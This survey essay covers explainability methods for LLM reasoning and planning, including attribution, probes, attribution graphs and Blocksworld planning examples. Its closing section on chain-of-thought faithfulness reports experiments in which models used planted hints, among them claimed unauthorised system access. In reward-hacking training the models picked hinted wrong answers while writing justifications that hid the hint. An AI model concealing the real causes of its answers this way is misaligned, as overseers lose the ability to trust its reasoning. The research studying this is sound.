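# Using explainability methods to improve reasoning and planning in large language models

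## Reasoning, planning and the methods used to explain them

Explainability research tries to make a model's internal logic and outputs understandable to people, a description close to the definition in *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025). Researchers first developed its methods for models that make one prediction at a time, such as whether a film review is positive. Large language models now write pages of reasoning before answering a mathematics question, or plans of several hundred actions. A method that can locate where such an output went wrong might also help improve the next one. Work on that possibility draws on the study of neural networks and the older study of automated planning, each of which has its own vocabulary.

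### How a language model writes and reasons

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, also known as a multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running total, the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write this for layer $l$, leaving out normalisation, as

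$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \text{attention}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts these scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes a thousand runs.

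Because the number of layers is fixed, a single run can do only a limited number of computations in sequence. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats this depth as the main bottleneck for reasoning that stays inside the activations. A chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, gets around this limit by using the text as external memory, since every written token becomes input to the next run. Some attention heads (the units that make up attention) specialise in reading this memory. In a counting task, one kind attends to "Step 4" while the model writes "Step 5". Pan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 benchmarks in which prompting for a chain of thought helped a lot in mathematics and symbolic logic, but helped little or did harm elsewhere.

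A reasoning step is one unit of a chain of thought, usually a sentence. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what caused the output, and a chain of thought can read well without being faithful.

A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought. The training reward is often verifiable, meaning that a program checks the final answer, so no human has to judge it. In the procedure that *ReSyn* (2026) describes, the trainer samples a question $Q$, and the model writes a group of candidate solutions $a_1, \ldots, a_G$. A verifier $V$ gives each solution a reward $r_i = V(a_i)$, which is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 otherwise. The trainer then updates the model's weights to make the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely.

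For mathematics, the verifier can be very simple. In the setup that *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes, the model puts its reasoning between two markers and its answer in a box, and the verifier compares the boxed answer with the known one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a correct answer in an unexpected format can fail this comparison.

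The check does not assess the reasoning that leads to the final answer. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used training algorithm, compares each solution's reward with the average for its group. If one of four solutions is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct solution is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. In its basic form, the algorithm rescales this difference and applies it to every token of the solution. Training therefore reinforces a pointless detour in a correct solution along with everything else. Credit assignment, which means deciding which tokens or steps deserve the reward earned by the final answer, is one place where an explanation method could plausibly help.

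### What a planning problem is

Planning, in the technical sense, means finding a sequence of actions that turns a starting state into one that satisfies a goal. A planner is a program that searches for such a sequence. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, define a classical planning problem by a domain, an initial state and a goal. The domain lists the facts that can be true or false and the actions available. Each action $a$ has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which consist of the facts it makes true (add) and the facts it makes false (del). If a state $s$ is the set of facts that are currently true, then $a$ is legal when $\text{prec}(a) \subseteq s$, and it leads to

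$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

Blocksworld is the standard toy domain. A hand moves blocks one at a time, and there are four kinds of move. A block is clear when nothing sits on it and the hand is not holding it.

| Move | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up X | X is on the table, X is clear, hand is empty | holding X | X is on the table, X is clear, hand is empty |
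| put down X | holding X | X is on the table, X is clear, hand is empty | holding X |
| unstack X from Y | X is on Y, X is clear, hand is empty | holding X, Y is clear | X is on Y, X is clear, hand is empty |
| stack X on Y | holding X, Y is clear | X is on Y, X is clear, hand is empty | holding X, Y is clear |

Three blocks are on a table, with C on top of A and B by itself. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

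```
start:   C            goal:   A
         A   B                B
                              C
```

Only two moves are legal at the start: unstack C from A, or pick up B. The hand cannot pick up A, because C is on it. This plan is valid:

1. unstack C from A
2. put down C
3. pick up B
4. stack B on C
5. pick up A
6. stack A on B

This one is invalid:

1. unstack C from A
2. put down C
3. pick up A
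4. stack A on B
5. pick up B
6. stack B on C

Its first four moves are legal and achieve half of the goal, but the fifth fails because A is now on B. Planning researchers call this arrangement the Sussman anomaly. Planners of the early 1970s that dealt with one half of a goal at a time had trouble with it.

A program can check any plan by applying the moves in order, stopping at the first unmet precondition, and testing whether the final state meets the goal. Planning is therefore as well suited to verifiable rewards as mathematics is. However, a plan can pass this check with unnecessary moves. In a worked example from PlanBench, GPT-4 takes six moves where four would do, and the plan counts as a success because the task required only a valid plan.

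Scores on such problems go out of date quickly. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, and the models of 2022 and 2023 did badly on them. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models and conventional planners in eight domains, with Blocksworld problems of up to 477 blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, the best conventional planner solved 234, and GPT-3.5 solved none.

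### What goes into an explanation and what comes out

Suppose a language model receives the three-block puzzle as text and begins its plan with "unstack C from A". There are several ways to explain that choice, and they need different materials.

Input attribution takes a prompt and an output, and returns a score for each word of the prompt. (Attribution in general is a score for how much one part of the input, the reasoning or the model contributed to an output.) The simplest version, in the notation of Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) in *Usable XAI*, removes or alters word $n$ of the prompt $x$ and records how far the probability of the output $\hat{y}$ falls:

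$$a_n = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid \tilde{x}_n)$$

If the model is using the puzzle's description properly, deleting "C is on A" should sharply lower the probability of its first move. Other versions use gradients, which estimate the same sensitivity without deleting anything. For a longer output, the method scores every input word against every output word and combines the scores, which takes more computation as the text gets longer.

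Attribution to training examples takes a trained model, one of its outputs and the training set, and scores each training example. The usual tool, the influence function, estimates how the output would change if that example had counted for more or less in training. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) mentions an early use of influence functions to find mislabelled examples.

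A contrastive explanation gives the reason a model or planner made one decision rather than a named alternative. For example, the planner unstacks C first, even though picking up B is also legal, because stacking B straight onto C would leave A under two blocks and the hand would have to take the pile apart again. Of the forms of explanation here, this is the closest to what a person usually wants to know.

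Probes and activation patching both require access to the model's internal activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from these activations, such as whether block A is clear after the second move. Researchers train it on activations $z$ with known labels, often in the form $\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(W_P z)$, without changing the language model. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it.

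Activation patching addresses that second point. It takes two runs of the model and a location inside it, copies the activations at that location from one run into the other, and returns the change in the output. With $o$ for the original activations, $\tilde{o}$ for their replacement and $F$ for an output such as a token's probability, the effect is

$$\Delta F = F(\text{do}(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})) - F(o)$$

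Zhang and colleagues illustrate patching with a model that knows the Space Needle is in Seattle. They first add noise to the words "Space Needle" so that the model no longer answers "Seattle". They then restore the clean activations one location at a time and measure how much of the answer returns. Restoring MLP outputs in the earlier layers at the words "Space Needle" had the strongest effect. Patching gives much better evidence of cause than probing does, but each location needs its own run of the model, and the replacement can push the network into a state it would never reach by itself.

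### From sparse features to attribution graphs

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron responds to several unrelated things. A feature is a direction in activation space that represents a recognisable concept. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that represents activations using a few features from a large set, typically 16 to 128 times as many as the activations have dimensions. It is trained to reconstruct the original activations from these features while keeping the number of active features small. Researchers can add a feature's direction to the activations to make a behaviour more or less likely, and a direction used this way is called a steering vector.

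A transcoder differs from a sparse autoencoder in what it reconstructs. It takes in the input of one layer's MLP and predicts that MLP's output, so it imitates a piece of computation and can link the features that go in with those that come out. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the equations for an MLP with input $h$ and output $h'$:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

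Here $z$ holds the feature activations, nearly all of which are zero on any one input, and $\tilde{h}'$ is the approximation of $h'$. The function $f$ is often a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to reduce the sum of the squared error between $h'$ and $\tilde{h}'$ and a penalty on the size of $z$. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used for the Qwen-3 models have 163,840 features per layer.

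An attribution graph is a map of which features caused which others, and the output, on one input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the current way of building one. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to every later layer as well as their own, though the one-layer kind also works. The construction starts by replacing each MLP with its transcoder plus an error term, equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong on this particular prompt. The substitute model then gives exactly the same output as the original. Next, the researchers freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at the values they had on this prompt. With those fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, input tokens and error terms. The contribution of a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

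$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from one to the other. A backward pass through the frozen network computes these weights for one target at a time. The resulting graph can have millions of edges, so a last stage prunes it. At the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning removes about nine nodes in ten and loses 20% of the behaviour that the graph accounts for.

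One of their cases is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph shows three paths to the output, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for saying the first letter of each word. "National" has almost no weight in the graph, probably because it acts mainly by steering attention. The method freezes attention and cannot explain it, so the graph records what information moved between positions but not why. The error terms guarantee that the substitute model matches the original output on one prompt, so this match is not evidence that the two work the same way inside. Researchers have to check by altering features in the original model and seeing whether the predicted changes follow. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which released software for drawing these graphs on open models, rightly says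 that they "(partially)" reveal the steps a model took.

Hanna and Ameisen built such graphs to look for latent planning, which happens in a model's activations and is not written down. They set two conditions for it. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word later and to prepare the text in between. For example, a model meets both conditions if it writes "an" because it is about to write "accountant". A probe could very accurately predict the future tokens of a model that can only recite 0, 2, 4, 6, but that model does not meet both conditions.

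### Three aims and the loop that the third one needs

People want explanations for different purposes, and research papers often shift between them. A doctor may want to know whether to trust a particular answer. An explanation serves that purpose if the doctor makes better decisions with it than without it, but Orgad and colleagues cite evidence that explanations do not reliably improve decisions. A researcher may want to understand how the model works, in which case the explanation has to predict what happens when someone intervenes on the parts it names. A developer may want a better model, and an explanation can satisfy its reader or describe the model accurately without helping to improve it.

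An explanation that achieves one aim often doesn't achieve the others. A fluent rationale can reassure a user while misleading the engineer fixing a fault, and a faithful attribution graph would mean little to a patient. Wu and colleagues call the use of explanations the neglected "last mile" of the field. Practitioners seem to agree. In a survey reported in *Position* (2026), a paper calling for firmer foundations in explainability research, 38.2% of respondents could not integrate explanations into their workflows. Orgad and colleagues propose a strict criterion: a finding about a model is actionable when it informs a decision that people would not otherwise have made and that has a goal other than interpretability itself.

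Using explanations to improve a model takes four stages: explain, diagnose, change and measure. Zhang and colleagues organise their survey around a similar sequence, which they call locate, steer and improve. Diagnosis is a separate stage because a score or a graph does not identify the fault by itself. For example, a model might keep writing "pick up A" while C is still on top of it, and input attribution might show that the words "C is on A" had almost no influence on the move. At least two faults would fit this explanation. The model may not represent the fact that A is covered, or it may represent the fact but fail to use it when choosing a move. A probe could help to tell these faults apart. More training on descriptions of states might fix the first, while a steering vector or a training reward aimed at the choice of move might fix the second.

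The measurement then has to use new puzzles and an independent plan checker, because a better attribution score would not show that the model plans better. It should also cover unrelated tasks, in case the change damaged performance on them. Orgad and colleagues also want a comparison with ordinary remedies such as prompting and fine-tuning. In the Blocksworld case, one simple alternative is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to check the preconditions of every move. If that works equally well, the explanation may be correct and still have contributed nothing to the improvement.

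Outside language models, researchers have in some cases used explainability methods to find a problem and then used what they found to improve the system. Orgad and colleagues describe a 2025 robot-learning study in which Agia and colleagues used influence functions to score the demonstrations in a robot's training data and identify the harmful ones. Agia and colleagues obtained state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original data.

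## Why explanation methods came late to reasoning and planning

The belief that explanation research has neglected reasoning and planning rests more on the judgement of people in the field than on counts of papers. Wu and colleagues (2024), who called the neglected step the "last mile", wrote that researchers often stop once they have an explanation and a picture of it, perhaps with a few remarks on the model's strengths and weaknesses. They blamed the cost of having people read explanations, and a habit of building statistical tools without asking what practitioners need. In *Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used attribution to study why plans fail. They made the narrower claim that much of the existing work dealt with tasks such as classification and left the difficulties of planning "underexplored", but they did so in a paragraph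 on related work and did not count papers.

Pan and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of how models carry out multi-step reasoning. They report that researchers have identified many of the components involved, but that "most work remains observational". *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) also places the whole subject at an early stage. These complaints are not all the same, because researchers could study planning extensively without using what they found, or use explanations often but only on classifiers.

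### How far the evidence supports the premise

Older counts show a concentration on classification. *From Explainable to Interpretable Deep Learning for Natural Language Processing in Healthcare* (2024) lists 35 papers on text classification, five on information extraction, four on named entity recognition and five on all other tasks. Methods that explain an already trained model appeared only in the classification and extraction papers. *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (2023), a survey of systems that give reasons for their outputs, includes reading comprehension, sentiment analysis, fact-checking and commonsense reasoning, but has no category for planning. The field was also small. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) found 107 papers from the main conferences of 2013 to 2019 with terms such as "explainability" in their titles, and kept only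 the 50 that concerned how a model reaches its result. None of these counts covers reasoning models, so they show where the field started but not how large the gap is today.

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence against the premise that nobody uses interpretability research. For *From Insights to Actions*, they built a citation graph of more than 185,000 papers around two leading language-processing conferences, surveyed 138 people and annotated 556 papers by hand. Researchers outside interpretability often cited its papers and said they built on its findings. However, a citation shows that a finding influenced someone's thinking, not that it made a model reason better. The graph also includes no conference papers from after 2023.

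Since then, researchers have studied reasoning much more. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on what happens inside these models, and most of the works it cites date from 2025. It covers probes that detect whether an answer is correct, steering vectors that control reflection, and analyses of which sentences most influence the answer. Practical use has grown more slowly. Hu and colleagues list "applied interpretability" as a future direction and describe only "initial success" in training, such as using attention patterns to shape rewards. Planning has received less attention than reasoning. The survey by Hu and colleagues has main divisions for training, reasoning and failures but none for planning, and Pan and colleagues leave creative planning out of theirs.

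### From one label to thousands of tokens

A classifier of film reviews produces one label, so it is clear what needs explaining. A reasoning model may write 5,000 words, and input attribution then has to combine the scores for all of them. Wu and colleagues point out that a plain average works badly because words such as "the" and "is" often get much larger scores than words that carry meaning. Researchers therefore have to normalise the scores first.

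When an explanation method scores how a prompt affects a generated answer, the scores apply to the answer's exact wording. A model can express the same verdict as "it is a positive review" or "the audience thinks the movie is great". If a change to the prompt makes the model favour the second phrasing, the first becomes less probable and the method registers an effect, even though the verdict is the same. A classifier doesn't have this problem because its labels are fixed.

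Each generated token also becomes input to the tokens after it. In the three-block puzzle, a model might write "A is now clear" and, several lines later, "pick up A". The move may depend mostly on that note, which in turn depends on the puzzle's description. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) criticises methods that add up only the prompt's direct influence on each output token, because they leave out this indirect influence. Suppose that 10% of the influence on a move comes directly from the prompt and 90% from the earlier reasoning, which itself depends entirely on the prompt. A direct-only method would attribute only 10% of the influence to the prompt, but the total is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1$. The paper proposes building a graph that includes the influence of generated tokens on each other, and adding up the influence along its paths.

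The same problem arises with questions about images. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes attributions that give high scores to intermediate reasoning tokens and low scores to the parts of the image that those tokens came from. FlashTrace, a method from early 2026, traces influence back through only a limited number of reasoning steps, so it can still miss the original evidence.

Sampling adds another difficulty, because a model may write different chains of thought for the same prompt, and an attribution computed on one of them explains only that text. A developer usually wants to know how changing a particular step would affect the final answer on average. To estimate this directly, researchers have to alter the step, let the model write many new continuations, and repeat the procedure for every other step. With 100 steps and 50 continuations for each, a single problem needs 5,000 continuations.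 *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) calls such repeated evaluation "computationally prohibitive" for long reasoning, and offers an approximation that attributes the outcome to the model's internal components without generating the continuations.

Many methods remove or alter words, which often produces unnatural text. If researchers delete "C is on A" from the puzzle, block C no longer has any position. The model may react to this missing information and respond differently than it would to a complete puzzle in which A was clear. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes one solution, ReAGent, which uses a second language model to propose natural replacements and so needs more computation.

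Words can also act together, so altering them one at a time can miss their joint effect. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) identifies the enormous number of combinations, together with the computation each query requires, as the main difficulty for language models. Some researchers reduce the number of combinations by scoring whole sentences first, then examining individual words only within the sentences that matter.

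### What a long answer costs to explain

Wu and colleagues compare how much computation five attribution methods need for a prompt of $N$ words and an answer of $M$ words. A forward pass is one run of the network over the text. A backward pass computes gradients from an output back to the input. The formulas give orders of growth, without constant factors. The last column uses $N = 200$, $M = 5{,}000$ and $S = 50$ integration steps.

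| Method | What it does | Forward passes | Backward passes | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Hides one prompt word at a time | $N$ | 0 | 200 forward |
| Gradient times input | Multiplies each word's vector by its gradient | 1 | $M$ | 1 forward, 5,000 backward |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients on a path from a reference input to the real one | $S$ | $S \times M$ | 50 forward, 250,000 backward |
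| LIME | Fits a simple model to $K$ altered prompts | $K$ | 0 | $K$ forward |
| Exact Shapley values | Averages each word's effect over all subsets of the other words | $2^N$ | 0 | $2^{200}$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$, forward |

If every pass took one second, masking would take a little over three minutes, gradient times input about 83 minutes, and integrated gradients almost three days. No computer could calculate exact Shapley values at this length, so people estimate them from a sample of subsets.

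Testing the effect of one masked word takes a single forward pass, because the answer already exists and one pass gives the probability of all its words. Testing every word of the prompt this way takes 200 passes. A researcher who also wants to know the effect of the model's own reasoning has to mask about 5,200 words, one pass for each, and every pass has to process a text of that length.

Some newer methods still have this problem. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses second derivatives as well as gradients, and the computation it requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of output tokens. In a test with a 14-billion-parameter model and inputs of 1,024 tokens, it needed 47 gigabytes of memory, and a less demanding approximation still needed 39.

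The large numbers of backward passes in the table come from computing a separate score for every pair of input and output words. Someone who only needs each input word's effect on the whole answer can combine the output probabilities first and work backwards once. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, do this by adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens in a stored response $y$:

$$F(x; y) = \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

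They run the model on the original prompt $x_1$ and on a copy $x_0$ in which an end-of-text token replaces each word under study. The difference $\Delta F = F(x_1; y) - F(x_0; y)$ measures how much those words together supported the response. One reverse pass then divides this difference into contributions $A_i$ from the individual words, with

$$\sum_i A_i = \Delta F$$

Contributions computed from an ordinary gradient would not add up to the right total, because a gradient describes very small changes and hiding a word is a large one. Liang and colleagues therefore use the slope between the two values that occurred at each operation in the network. If the input to a ReLU goes from −3 to 1, its output goes from 0 to 1, so the slope is $1/4$. The gradient at 1 is 1, which would predict a rise of 4 in the output.

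On Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, the method took 11.4 seconds in total for 16 examples. Liang and colleagues tested its accuracy by hiding the highest-ranked words first and measuring how quickly the response became less probable. The method had the best average score of seven on 10 of 13 tasks. It did worse when the relevant evidence was scattered. The top tenth of the ranking contained 67% of the relevant tokens when there were two hidden items to find, but 14% when there were eight.

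The amount of computation required is therefore a good explanation for the slow start, but a weaker reason for delay now, at least for attributing a whole answer to its prompt. Some other difficulties remain. DeltaTrace holds the response fixed, so it explains why that exact text was probable but cannot show what the model would have written instead. Liang and colleagues tested how accurate the scores were and how much computation they took, but not whether anyone could use them to improve the model's reasoning.

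Methods that look inside the model can also be expensive. Hu and colleagues write that the number of parameters, the length of the reasoning and the cost of training together make sparse autoencoders prohibitively expensive for large reasoning models and controlled experiments hard to run.

### Readable reasoning and closed models

Reasoning models also seemed to come with their own explanations. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that a chain of thought is in a sense "pre-interpreted", because it consists of statements in ordinary language, whereas activations need decoding. The paper adds that the value of this depends on whether the chain accurately reflects the internal process. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) is less careful. It presents chain-of-thought prompting as an effective way to understand a model's rationale,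 although it also cites cases in which models wrote plausible justifications for wrong answers.

Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning4Sciences*, go further and say that reasoning turns an opaque model into an "explainable and interpretable inference engine". In the same passage, they mention a medical model that was 95% accurate even though 68% of its logic was clinically incorrect.

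In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how common this attitude is. They collected 1,000 papers on chains of thought from April 2024 to June 2025 and had GPT-4o classify excerpts from each. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or a safety claim depended on the chain accurately describing the model's computation, as when researchers diagnose a model's errors by reading its chain of thought. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous systems (14 of 37), though both samples are small. This dependence is risky because a written chain can misrepresent what caused the answer. It probably also slowed work on other explanation methods, since few people will run thousands of backward passes when they think they can just read the explanation, but nobody has measured that effect.

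A more straightforward obstacle is that gradient methods, probes and activation patching all need the model's internals, which companies that sell access to a model usually keep private. Wu and colleagues wanted to detect false statements in ChatGPT's answers but could not obtain its gradients, so they computed attributions on a small open model, Vicuna-7B, as it processed ChatGPT's prompts and answers. A classifier trained on these attributions was 70.2% accurate, against 73.0% for a fact-checking tool that used GPT-4. This may be good enough for detecting errors, but the attributions describe how Vicuna processes the text and cannot show why ChatGPT wrote it.

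The bandit method for context attribution avoids the problem by altering the context and observing only the responses, so it reveals nothing about the model's internal workings. Outsiders who want to study those have to use open models, and they often choose small ones. Some use much smaller models still, and Pan and colleagues point out that most of the evidence on how multi-step reasoning emerges during training comes from toy models trained from scratch on synthetic tasks. It is an open question whether reasoning emerges the same way in large models.

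### Reasoning improved without explanations

While these obstacles held explanation research back, models became much better at reasoning by other means. Hu and colleagues describe the dominant method as fine-tuning on worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, the 2025 model that they treat as a pioneer, learned through verifiable rewards to write longer chains of thought and to reflect on its own work. This method doesn't require knowing which parts of the network are responsible for the reasoning, and Hu and colleagues say that such models largely remain "black boxes". Planning improved too, as the results of Corrêa and colleagues show.

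Someone could make a good case from this record that progress does not need explanations. A verifier easily provides a training signal for as many problems as people can generate. Training then adjusts billions of weights together and can find solutions that no researcher would have thought of. An explanation has to be interpreted correctly, and it often leads to the repair of only one fault. By the time researchers have traced that fault, developers may have replaced the model. The repair may not carry over to the new one, since many findings about internal mechanisms do not hold across architectures or even across training runs, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. The same money could have paid for more training. On this view, explanations may be valuable for science or safety, but they are a poor way to make a model reason better.

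Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, argues that explainability is a "structural necessity" because doctors, regulators and people affected by a decision need to be able to understand and contest it. He quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on a "race between interpretability and model intelligence". These are good reasons to want explanations, but they don't show that progress in reasoning depends on them, since a model could become steadily better at reasoning while remaining impossible to hold to account.

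Checking only a model's final answer misses some faults and may encourage others. Pan and colleagues describe models that answer two-step factual questions by using a memorised link between the first item and the answer, skipping the step in between. In one study they cite, performance fell by nearly a factor of three when researchers removed the questions that allowed such shortcuts. Rewarding correct answers reinforces these shortcuts, as well as unnecessary steps.

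Hu and colleagues give further examples in their survey. Accuracy tends to rise and then fall as reasoning gets longer, and models often keep reasoning after reaching a correct answer, even though their activations contain information about whether it is correct. Reinforcement learning can make models more likely to attempt questions that have no answer. Many useful tasks have no automatic verifier.

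Researchers also disagree about what this kind of training adds. Hu and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which the original model caught up with its trained version when both had many attempts at each problem. This suggests that training mainly made the model more likely to choose solutions it could already produce. In other experiments, models produced new solutions after training, and later work suggests that this happens when the model has already learned the basic skills. If this training does have a limit, it would help to know what causes it.

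Still, developers can deal with several of these faults without looking inside the model. They can penalise long answers, reward a model for declining impossible questions, or write test problems that rule out a known shortcut. Large gains in reasoning so far have not depended on explanations. Explanations might still reduce the resources needed for the next gains, but finding out requires a comparison with ordinary training that uses the same resources.

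## Written reasoning as an explanation

When a reasoning model fails, a developer can start by reading its chain of thought, which requires no access to activations and almost no computation. Suppose a model working on the three-block puzzle tries to pick up A while C is still on top of it, and its chain of thought contains the sentence "A is clear, so I can pick it up". That sentence is false, but it may not have caused the illegal move. The model may have chosen the move earlier and then written a sentence to fit, in which case teaching it to describe the blocks correctly wouldn't prevent the next failure.

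A step's validity as reasoning is therefore separate from its faithfulness, and *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that researchers check both. Reading is often enough to judge validity, and models can do much of the reading. The BIG-Bench Mistake benchmark tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a chain of thought. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, report that GPT-4 found it in 17.1% of chains about matching brackets and 62.3% of chains about tracking shuffled objects, while o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, found it in 88.7% and 92.0%. Researchers need an experiment to find out whether a wrong step caused the wrong answer.

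### Inserting a hint

One kind of experiment plants a known cause in the prompt and checks whether the model reports it:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say D.
2. Ask it again with a hint in the prompt that the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to C.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

The faithfulness score is then

$$\frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer in which the chain mentions the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

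Models sometimes change their answers by chance, so researchers also have to check that switches to the hinted option are more common than switches to the others.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to test whether a model's written reasoning mentions a bias planted in the prompt. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was (A). The accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 fell by as much as 36% when the bias pointed to wrong answers, and the models wrote plausible justifications for those answers without mentioning the pattern.

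Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic repeated the test on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an answer. Others were claims that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system, together with the answer found there. Averaged over all types of hint, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and R1 in 39%. For the group of hints that included the unauthorised access, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. The unfaithful chains were on average much longer than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

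Chen and colleagues then tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning would make written reasoning more faithful. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems, expecting that a model which relied more on its written reasoning would also report its reasons more often. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, faithfulness rose by 63% in relative terms, then levelled off at 28%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose by 41% in relative terms and levelled off at 20%.

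In another experiment, researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the test environments they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. One model was asked which of four things raises the risk of cancer, with a hint pointing to fish, and it wrote a long argument for fish. A developer who read only that argument would probably conclude that the model lacked medical knowledge and train it on more medical data, even though the reward had caused the error.

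These results may be too pessimistic about reasoning models in general. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which reasoning models (QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1) were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though the study tested only hints that appealed to a user's opinion. The scores also come from models from early 2025. Anthropic's later system cards report that newer Claude models no longer follow such hints, although some outside researchers dispute this. If the system cards are right, the test can't measure faithfulness in those models.

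The test also covers only one cause, which the researcher chose in advance, so a high score doesn't show that the rest of the chain is accurate. A low score is still strong evidence that a model leaves things out.

### Cutting and corrupting the chain

Other experiments keep the prompt fixed and change the reasoning. In Anthropic's *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) developed several of these and ran them on Claude models. In the simplest, they cut the chain of thought off after a few steps, made the model answer immediately and compared the result with its original answer. If the model gives the same answer with none of its reasoning, the reasoning probably wasn't needed. In another, they inserted a mistake into a step and let the model continue from there. In a third, they reworded the chain to check whether its exact phrasing carries information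 that its meaning does not.

Lanham and colleagues found that models' answers sometimes did not depend on their written reasoning. This dependence varied greatly between tasks and tended to be weaker in larger models. *Measuring AI Reasoning* concludes that a chain of reasoning is weak evidence about the underlying computation when changing it has little effect on the answer.

This conclusion is harder to draw for reasoning models, which often detect the damage. Von Recum and colleagues tested nine open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine had solved. They split each chain into steps and interrupted it at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. At each point they applied seven changes, one at a time, and had the same model write eight continuations after each change, for a total of 168,000 continuations per model. A model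 passed a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the correct answer.

| Change | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Continuation | Added a correct step written by another model |
| Paraphrase | Reworded the whole chain up to that point |
| Random characters | Filled a third of the current step with noise |
| Wikipedia text | Replaced the current step with an unrelated paragraph |
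| Wrong step | Added faulty reasoning |
| False fact | Inserted an invented mathematical statement |
| Unrelated chain | Replaced the current step with the start of reasoning on another topic |

Most models recovered from nearly every change to their reasoning, and the larger ones recovered more reliably. Changes near the beginning did the most harm. After a Wikipedia paragraph about slavery and the American Constitution, one model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and that it should refocus. Averaged over the models, the Wikipedia paragraph more than tripled the length of the reasoning.

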